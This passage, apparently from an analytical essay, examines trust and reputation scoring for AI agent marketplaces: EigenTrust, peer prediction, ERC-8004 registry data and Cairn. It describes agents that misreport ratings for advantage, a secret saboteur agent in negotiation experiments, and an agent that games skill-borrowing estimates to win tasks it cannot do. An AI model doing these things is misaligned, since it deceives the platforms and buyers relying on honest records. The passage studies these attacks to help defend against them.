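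The simulations also assumed that the network calculated the scores correctly. In the distributed version of EigenTrust, several other peers calculate each peer's score, and a majority vote settles any disagreement. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that a group controlling more than 40% of the network could influence those votes, so their good results for larger malicious groups depend on someone outside the group calculating the scores. A platform that computes all the scores itself avoids this problem, provided users trust the platform.

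Kamvar and colleagues discussed two further attacks without simulating them. In one, an operator could create thousands of identities, use each for one bad delivery and then discard it, taking over the 10% of orders reserved for peers with a score of zero. With 1,000 such identities and ten honest newcomers, each newcomer would win about one order in 10,000. They proposed making each new member solve a puzzle that computers couldn't solve, but this doesn't help in a market where the legitimate members are also programs.

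The other attacker serves a virus on every hundredth request and behaves well otherwise. EigenTrust doesn't address this case, since 99 good dealings and one bad one still give the attacker a count of 98. A supplier could also be honest on small orders and cheat on a large one, because the count weights all dealings equally.

None of these attackers resembles agent C, which does good work and misreports only to improve its own position. This may be the most common kind of manipulation in a market of profit-seeking agents, but the 2003 experiments did not test how much it would distort the scores.

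### Paying for honest ratings

A platform could pay for truthful ratings instead of making false ones useless. But someone has to judge which ratings are truthful, and often the only evidence is what other buyers say. Simply paying raters for agreeing with one another doesn't work. Loiseau's slides note that customers who have a bad experience with a well-regarded seller would expect others to report good ones, and so wouldn't report their own.

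The slides present an alternative called peer prediction. The platform uses each rating to update its forecast of what another buyer will report, and pays the rater according to how accurate that forecast turns out to be. In Loiseau's example, a supplier is equally likely to be good or bad. A buyer has a good experience with a good supplier 85% of the time and with a bad one 45% of the time. A buyer should therefore expect the next buyer to have a good experience with probability 0.71 after a good experience of its own, and 0.54 after a bad one. Because 0.54 is still more than half, a bonus for agreement would lead a buyer with a bad experience to report a good one.

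Under the scoring rule in the slides, the payment is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the other buyer's actual report. A platform would add a constant to make payments positive. If the other buyer is honest, the expected payments are as follows:

| The rater's experience | Truthful report | False report |
|---|---|---|
| Good | −0.60 | −0.67 |
| Bad | −0.69 | −0.76 |

Honesty is the better choice in both cases. But if both buyers always report a good experience, each gets −0.34, more than either can expect from honesty, so always praising is also an equilibrium. Loiseau's slides describe such outcomes as less likely, which may be fair for strangers who can't coordinate. That judgment is less reassuring when one operator runs both raters, or when many raters are copies of the same model and reason alike.

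The payment must also exceed what the rater could gain elsewhere by rating falsely. Tang cites a field experiment on eBay in which an established seller earned 8.1% more under its usual identity than under new ones. If reputation is worth that much to a supplier, a small bonus for honest reviews is unlikely to persuade it to praise a close rival.

### What tests with AI agents have found

Recent experiments with AI agents address parts of the problem. In *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, Xia and Wang (2026) studied how a platform should assign tasks to agents with different skills. They used records of 14 agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps. A program checks whether each task succeeded, so no agent could lie about another's work.

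Because an agent may have little or no record in a skill, the platform borrows evidence from related skills and gives it a lower weight, β. Xia and Wang showed that an attacker can exploit this with a perfect record in one easy skill and no record in the target skill. The estimate for the target skill is a weighted average, so when all the evidence is borrowed, β cancels from the numerator and denominator. One success in the easy skill then produces a perfect estimate, however small β is.

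In testing, this attack raised the platform's regret from 0 to 0.94. Regret is the gap in true competence, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the best available agent and the one the platform chooses, so the platform went from choosing the best agent to choosing a nearly useless one. Refusing to borrow evidence from other skills for agents with no direct record limits the attack but doesn't end it. An attacker can fail one task in the target skill to create a direct record, then complete 100 easy tasks in another skill. With β = 0.1, those 100 tasks count as 10 successes, so the attacker's estimated competence in the target skill is 10/11, or 0.91.

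EigenTrust's spies do the same when they use a reputation for providing good files to influence who else gets trusted. The experiment shows that verifying every outcome doesn't prevent this kind of reputation transfer, because all the evidence can be genuine. Xia and Wang add that methods like EigenTrust become relevant again when platforms must rely on assessments that no program can check.

Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, tested whether agents based on language models can produce such assessments. Five agents negotiated a series of deals that each needed four votes to pass, while one of them secretly tried to prevent any agreement. The agents updated their trust in one another after every game and identified the saboteur within a few games. That knowledge raised the rate of agreement by up to 23 percentage points, but only when the agents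 were explicitly told how to use it.

This suggests that AI agents can supply informative local trust when they have no reason to distort it. All the ratings in the experiment were private, so the saboteur had nothing to gain from a false one. If the agents had pooled their ratings through EigenTrust, the saboteur's ratings would soon have carried little weight, because the others had learned to distrust it. But an agent that negotiated fairly and lied only in its ratings would have kept its influence.

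## Do marketplaces of AI agents meet the conditions?

ERC-8004, the blockchain standard for registering AI agents, makes every rating public, so anyone can check whether the ratings in a real market meet EigenTrust's conditions. They meet them poorly, mainly because clients rate agents but almost nobody rates the clients, a problem unrelated to fraud.

### What the registries hold

The standard went live on Ethereum on January 29, 2026. It defines three registries, with one copy of each per blockchain. The Identity Registry gives an agent a transferable token that points to a file describing the agent and its services. The Reputation Registry stores ratings, each a number with up to two free-text tags for what it measures. The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, such as a second party re-running the job.

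*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* analyses the records on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base up to May 13, 2026, and finds no working Validation Registry on any of them.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
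| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings without evidence of a dealing | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no rating left once those are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most of the 173,473 registrations are placeholders. In a wider count, *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) found 386,665 registrations and 527,270 ratings on 26 networks, but they were concentrated on different networks. BSC had 62% of the registrations and 2% of the ratings, while Base had about 10% of the registrations and 79% of the ratings.

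A rating can link to a file containing a proof of payment or a task ID, but the contract neither requires the file nor checks it. On Base, 92.6% of ratings with a payment proof came from flagged reviewers, the same proportion as among ratings with no evidence. The researchers also searched for payments directly and found that only 6.2% of Base reviewers had ever sent a transfer of the kind x402 uses. The others may have used free services or paid another way, but nothing on record connects them to a purchase.

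### How far to trust the Sybil figures

The flags are based on where a reviewer's money came from. A new wallet needs some currency to pay network fees, and the first transfer into it is recorded permanently. The researchers traced every reviewer's wallet back through these first transfers and grouped the reviewers that shared a source.

This test may wrongly link unrelated reviewers who were first funded by the same exchange, or by a platform that sets up wallets for its users, because it excludes only funders that are smart contracts. It also misses an operator who funds each wallet from a separate source. A shared funder is at most a sign of coordination, since a monitoring service that honestly tests agents from ten wallets would look like a Sybil operator too.

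In the largest groups, though, the reviewers' behaviour supports the accusation. On BSC, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of all ratings on that chain, and 73% of their ratings were exactly 70. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 were never active again. The funding test excludes smart contracts as funders, so it can miss operators like this one as well as wrongly flag bystanders.

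TrustAgent's *Most ERC-8004 reputation is manufactured*, a later sweep of Base by a company that sells agent scores, applied the company's own filter to 150 randomly chosen agents and flagged only 8.8% of their ratings. The company explains the gap by saying that the earlier study counted ratings, so a few industrial operations dominated the result. That can't be the whole explanation, because the earlier study also counted agents and found that 86.8% of them would lose every rating. A filter that looks for shared funders may find fewer of them in a sample of 498 ratings than in the full record. The two studies also disagree on the number of rated agents. TrustAgent found 27,615 in July, fewer than the 28,592 counted in May, although nobody can delete a rating from the registry. The true share of coordinated ratings is therefore uncertain, but it would have to be far below the published figures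 for most Base agents to have a usable record.

### What EigenTrust would do with one-way ratings

What follows is a calculation from EigenTrust's rules, not a measurement of a running system.

A designer would first have to turn the ratings into local trust, which is awkward because the same field holds scores out of 5, scores out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenues in dollars. If a client records 80 for one agent's quality and 4,000 for another's revenue, plain normalisation gives the second agent 98% of the client's trust. The designer could perhaps solve this by using only ratings with one tag and one scale.

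Now let the pre-trusted set consist of clients, with client i's share of the restart written p_i, and suppose each of them has rated somebody. Agents rate nobody, so their rows are empty, and EigenTrust sends the trust of an empty row to the pre-trusted set. Write K for the clients' total score and S for the agents'. In each round the clients pass 1 − a of their total to agents, and the agents return everything they hold. The stationary vector therefore satisfies

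S = (1 − a)K and K + S = 1

which gives K = 1/(2 − a) and S = (1 − a)/(2 − a). Clients receive score only in proportion to p, so client i ends up with p_i/(2 − a), and agent j with

t_j = ((1 − a)/(2 − a)) × sum_i p_i c_ij

The sum is the average share of trust that the pre-trusted clients give agent j. The factor in front is 0.46 at a = 0.15 and is the same for every agent, so the restart weight does not change the agents' relative scores.

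A client outside the pre-trusted set scores zero and its ratings have no effect, so an operator could create a million reviewers without changing any score. But honest reviewers outside the set have no effect either, which would leave most agents on these registries with a score of zero. Reviewers on Base have left 40 ratings each on average. Twenty pre-trusted reviewers who each left 40 ratings could cover at most 800 of the 28,592 rated agents.

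The iteration is also unnecessary for ranking the agents. If the scores start from p, the first round already puts the agents in their final proportions, and later rounds only shift the total between clients and agents. Averaging a few rows in a spreadsheet would give the same ranking. With a = 0, the shifting never ends, as in the market with one client and three suppliers.

If the designers pre-trust agents instead of clients, the scores are even less informative. The pre-trusted agents rate nobody, so their trust returns to the pre-trusted set, and the final scores equal the pre-trust distribution p.

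*MiniRep* (2026), a method for combining answers from several agents debating a question, contains a similar case. It uses EigenTrust as a baseline for weighting the agents, but they don't rate one another, so every row of the trust matrix holds the same quality feedback. One round therefore replaces any current scores with that row, mixed with the restart, and later rounds change nothing.

### The list of clients does the work

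ERC-8004 closely resembles EigenTrust here but doesn't use eigenvectors. Its function for summarising an agent's ratings requires the caller to name the clients whose ratings should count, because an average over all clients would be open to Sybil attack. The named clients play the role of p. The remaining difference is that the registry averages the ratings themselves, while EigenTrust averages how each client divides its trust.

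Suppose the list contains clients G and H. G has rated only agent M, at 40 out of 100. H has rated both M and another agent, N, at 90.

| | M | N |
|---|---|---|
| Registry average | 65 | 90 |
| EigenTrust, a = 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.11 |

EigenTrust ranks M first because G had a full unit of trust to give and could give it only to M. If the designer ignores ratings below a pass mark of 50, M and N tie, which still hides G's dissatisfaction with M. On the other hand, the registry lets a listed client post a value as large as 10^38 or rate the same agent repeatedly (one pair on Base had 1,181 ratings), and either would swamp the other clients. EigenTrust limits client i's influence to p_i, however large or numerous its ratings are.

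With both methods, the designer still has to decide whom to put on the list, which is hard. A designer could avoid this choice by giving every reviewer an equal share of p, but flagged reviewers would then control 90.6% of the weight on Base and 59.2% on BSC. On Ethereum they would control 73.5%, up from 41.4% when every rating counts equally, because they gave fewer ratings on average than other reviewers there.

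EigenTrust could produce strange results on the July data from Base. One agent had 280,882 ratings, three quarters of the record, but they came from only 62 addresses. Since each reviewer has one unit of trust, that agent could get at most 0.6% of the agents' total score. Another agent had ratings from 7,420 of the 11,040 reviewers. Only 1,151 reviewers had rated more than one agent, so at least 6,269 had rated only this one. If their ratings were positive, they would give it all their trust, and it would get at least 57% of the agents' total score.

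TrustAgent counted 9,889 of those one-time reviewers, or 89.6% of all reviewers. Normalisation discards their actual ratings, so a score of 1 out of 100 and a score of 100 both become a full unit of trust.

### When reviewers also receive ratings

The formula stops holding once some agents buy from others and rate them. Suppose G is the only pre-trusted client and divides its trust evenly between M and N, and M has bought from a fourth agent, O, and rated it well. At a = 0.15, M and N score 0.19 each and O scores 0.16. G has never dealt with O, so averaging G's ratings couldn't have given O a score, but the iteration does. M's rating of O also makes the graph aperiodic, so the scores converge even at a = 0.

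But the same link also lets fake agents and strategic ratings affect the scores. If M's owner created O, O still scores 0.16. A one-way market avoids both problems because agents don't give ratings. A seller would find it hard to manipulate the one-way result without winning over, bribing or impersonating a pre-trusted client.

The first draft of the standard would have made such chains easy to find. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required every participant, including clients, to register as an agent, and allowed an agent to play several roles. The ratings an agent gave as a buyer and those it earned as a seller would therefore have belonged to the same identity. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC 8004*, no longer required clients to register. It only recommended that an agent rate others from the wallet listed in its own registration, so that services could link its ratings to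 that registration. Both drafts required the rated agent to authorise a client before the client could leave feedback, but the deployed contract does not.

Few such chains appear in the data. OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, which covers Ethereum from launch to June 9, 2026, found that most feedback came from ordinary wallets and that registered agents rarely rated each other. About 95% of agents had no clients. Of the 1,652 agents with clients, 1,473 had only one. With so few raters per agent, even a perfectly honest network would have hardly any alternative paths for trust to flow through.

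The data don't quite support OB-David's conclusion that people outside the agent population do most of the rating. Wallets aren't labeled by whether a person or a program controls them, and an agent that ignores the recommendation about its listed wallet looks like an outsider. Readers of the study also pointed out that agents may evaluate one another without recording it on a blockchain, and Ethereum's fees are higher than those on Base, where most of the ratings are. Agents may well have a richer network of trust than the ratings show, but EigenTrust can use only what is recorded.

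In some designs, every agent that rates others is also rated. In *Deliberative Curation*, the proposal for shared knowledge bases, agents review one another's contributions, and newcomers must work on low-stakes topics before they can review. EigenTrust suits a closed community like this better than an open market, because agents are rated on the same kind of work they do when they judge others.

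### Services that run EigenTrust anyway

OpenRank offers EigenTrust as a service. Customers supply a table of trust between parties and a list of seeds, the equivalent of p, and the calculation runs inside secure hardware. OpenRank's published code sets the restart weight to 0.5. That choice doesn't affect the ranking in a one-way market, but it matters a lot where chains exist. O in the example above would get half of M's score instead of 85%, and an agent five steps from the seeds could hold at most about 3% of the total.

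The code treats a score as settled when it changes by less than 0.01 in a round. With a restart weight of 0.5, the total error at least halves each round, so it soon becomes small. But if the scores sum to 1 across thousands of agents, nearly all of them are far below 0.01, and the program may stop before the smaller scores are in the right order. A separate function finds every agent that the seeds can reach along trust arrows, since only those agents can score above zero.

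According to EigenCloud, which provides the checking for these calculations, the customer publishes the input data, the algorithm version and its settings. A node then runs the job and posts a commitment to the result. Verifiers can repeat the calculation, and an operator that reported a wrong result can lose the money it staked. This guards against false calculations, a weakness of the original distributed EigenTrust, but not against false ratings in the input. Correctly calculated scores would pass verification even if the ratings came from 80 throwaway wallets.

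Two smaller projects apply EigenTrust directly to ERC-8004. Pfand8004's *Reputation is a graph property, not a number you type* uses the standard formula with restart on ratings and payments together, with trust starting from what it calls a "human root". Payments are harder to fake than ratings because they cost money, although an operator who pays its own agent gets most of the money back. Like ratings, payments run from buyer to seller, so adding them creates chains only where an agent both sells and buys.

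Pfand8004 also proposes a deposit to reduce missing ratings. A buyer pays 10% on top of the fee and gets it back after posting feedback. This should leave fewer buyers silent, including those who would stay silent strategically. But the deposit doesn't reward accuracy, so a buyer in a hurry can reclaim it by posting any number.

The other project is Agent Veil Protocol. Its developer, writing as OlegB, claims in *What Ethereum's agent identity standard deliberately leaves open* that if 50 agents vouch for each other but nobody else trusts them, their effect on the scores is "mathematically zero". As with any closed ring, this holds if the scores restart from a pre-trusted set that includes none of those agents. But the suspicious wallets on Base don't vouch for each other. They rate others outside their group and need no ratings in return, so whether they count depends entirely on whether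 p includes them.

### Pooling evidence without weighting the raters

Since the iteration adds little in one-way markets, a designer might drop it and focus on the evidence instead. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this, called Cairn, which collects ratings of agents, tools and data sources. A rating s runs from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless), and its weight w is 1 if the rater used the service and 0.5 if the rater only inspected it. For each service, Cairn keeps two running totals, α for good evidence and β for bad, which both start at 1. A new rating adds ws to α and w(1 − s) to β. Between ratings, the part of each total above 1 decays with a half-life of three days.

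The estimated quality is μ = α/(α + β). Cairn then pulls this estimate towards 0.5 according to how much evidence there is:

c = n/(n + 3), score = cμ + (1 − c)/2

where n is the evidence that remains, α + β − 2. An unrated service scores 0.5 with a confidence c of zero, so a buyer can tell it apart from a mediocre one, which EigenTrust's zeros don't allow. A single rating of 0 lowers a new service's score only to 0.458.

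Ten perfect ratings in quick succession produce a score of 0.82. If no more arrive, the score falls to 0.72 after three days and is back at 0.50 within a month. This suits services with constant traffic, but a good supplier who gets one order a month would always look like a newcomer, and a cheat with ten ratings of 0 could wait two weeks and return at 0.49. *Deliberative Curation* handles the supplier's problem differently by making both totals fade in proportion, so an inactive agent keeps its estimated quality and loses only the weight of evidence behind it.

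Chard and colleagues tested the scoring in simulations, averaging each result over 100 runs, with agents that lied, colluded, slandered everyone else, or behaved well for a while before turning bad. With honest raters, the scores of unreliable agents came within 0.017 of their true success rates on average, which is more useful than a ranking. The system caught 95% of the agents that turned bad within the simulated period.

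The results depended heavily on how buyers used the scores. The researchers measured detection by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of bad agents that a method flags with the share of flagged agents that are bad.

| How buyers choose | F1 for detecting liars |
|---|---|
| At random | 1.00 |
| With probability proportional to score | 0.94 |
| Only among agents above a fixed score and confidence | 0.07 |

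The strict filter fails because agents that get no orders get no ratings, so evidence against them never accumulates. The 0.07 means that nobody could tell a liar from an honest newcomer. It doesn't mean that buyers fared badly, since the filter also kept orders away from unrated agents. EigenTrust reserves 10% of choices for peers with a score of zero to avoid the same problem.

Cairn gives all raters equal standing, so it depends on an honest majority. Slanderers who rated every honest agent at 0 did almost no damage while they were in the minority. As they approached half of the population, Cairn began to mark honest agents as untrustworthy, first some and soon nearly all of them. Colluding groups had a similar effect. On Ethereum, where flagged reviewers wrote 41.4% of the ratings, pooling ratings this way might still work for many agents. On BSC and Base, where they wrote more than 90%,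 it would mostly reproduce the flagged reviewers' opinions, at least if the flags are right. EigenTrust doesn't need an honest majority, but it does need honest members in p and fails badly without them.

Cairn also tries to make rating automatic. An add-on for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends each tool call and part of its result to a small model, which writes the rating. Honest buyers no longer have effort as a reason not to rate, but buyers who want to distort the record can still turn the add-on off or change it.

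A model also served as judge on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where it rated three comments by each of 5,000 active agents. The ratings had almost no correlation with the agents' karma on the site (r = 0.02). A second model that rated some of the same comments largely agreed with the first (r = 0.85). The two models could share a bias, and good comments don't show that an agent completes jobs reliably. Still, the near-zero correlation is a reason for caution about trust scores that mostly count partners, as EigenTrust does when ratings are mutual.

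Warnings are also harder to find than praise, so a buyer who finds no warnings can't assume a service is safe. When asked to find the service an agent had used for a given task, Cairn listed it among the first five results 72% of the time if its reviews were mostly good, and 34% of the time if they were mostly bad.

### One score per skill

Pooled scores like EigenTrust's are of limited use if an agent is good at one job and bad at another. In *AgentReputation*, Chishti and Oyinloye (2026) argue that competence in one kind of software task doesn't reliably carry over to another, and they propose a separate reputation card for each context. Tomašev and colleagues add that an agent can inflate a general reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. *TrustFlow* addresses this by spreading topic-specific reputation through the network, whereas Xia and Wang drop the network and estimate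 how good each agent is at each skill.

The 14 agents in the AppWorld records all attempted the same 168 tasks. The agents combined four designs with four language models, none newer than 2024. Different agents were best at phone tasks, payments and music. Sending every task to the best all-round agent gave a success rate of 48.8%. Choosing the best agent for each skill raised it to 54.2%, and choosing the best agent for each task with perfect foresight would have raised it to 79.8%. On a score that gives partial credit, the gain from choosing by skill was 0.041.

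Xia and Wang call this a small but genuine gain, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because they picked the best agents and measured their success on the same records. Under that procedure, choosing the best agent for each skill can't do worse than choosing the best all-rounder, even if all the differences between skills are luck. With 24 tasks per skill, chance alone moves an agent's success rate by about 10 percentage points, more than the 5.4 points gained. On a harder set of 380 tasks, the gain on the partial-credit score shrank to 0.010. Separate scores may help much more in a market of real specialists, as Xia and Wang expect, but the results from these agents don't establish that.

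Borrowing evidence from related skills helps when agents have short records. In simulations where agents differed widely and had one recorded attempt per skill, it reduced regret from 0.176 to 0.107. But it also enabled the attack that raised regret from 0 to 0.94, in which an agent used a perfect record in note-taking to win phone tasks. The researchers deliberately chose two skills in which agents' results were strongly correlated (0.86), so borrowing seemed well justified. Borrowing only as much as the measured correlation supports was no safer, because the correlation held for agents in general but not for the attacker.

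### When a program can check the work

Xia and Wang also make a more basic argument against EigenTrust. A result that a program has checked is worth the same whoever reports it, so the reporter's trustworthiness doesn't matter. Attempts per skill are still scarce, and propagating trust from rater to rater doesn't add more of them.

ERC-8004 mixes checkable results with opinions that nobody can verify. Some of its tags record things a machine can test, such as whether an agent is reachable, how quickly it responds and how often it is online. A buyer who doubts one of these ratings can easily rerun the test. Other common tags, such as "trust" and "quality", are matters of judgement, and there may be no easy way to test a translation or a piece of research. A reviewer's credibility matters most for these ratings, but the registries hold almost no information about it. Until services exist that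 score reviewers, a buyer who wants to weigh opinions has to decide which reviewers to believe before any algorithm can help.
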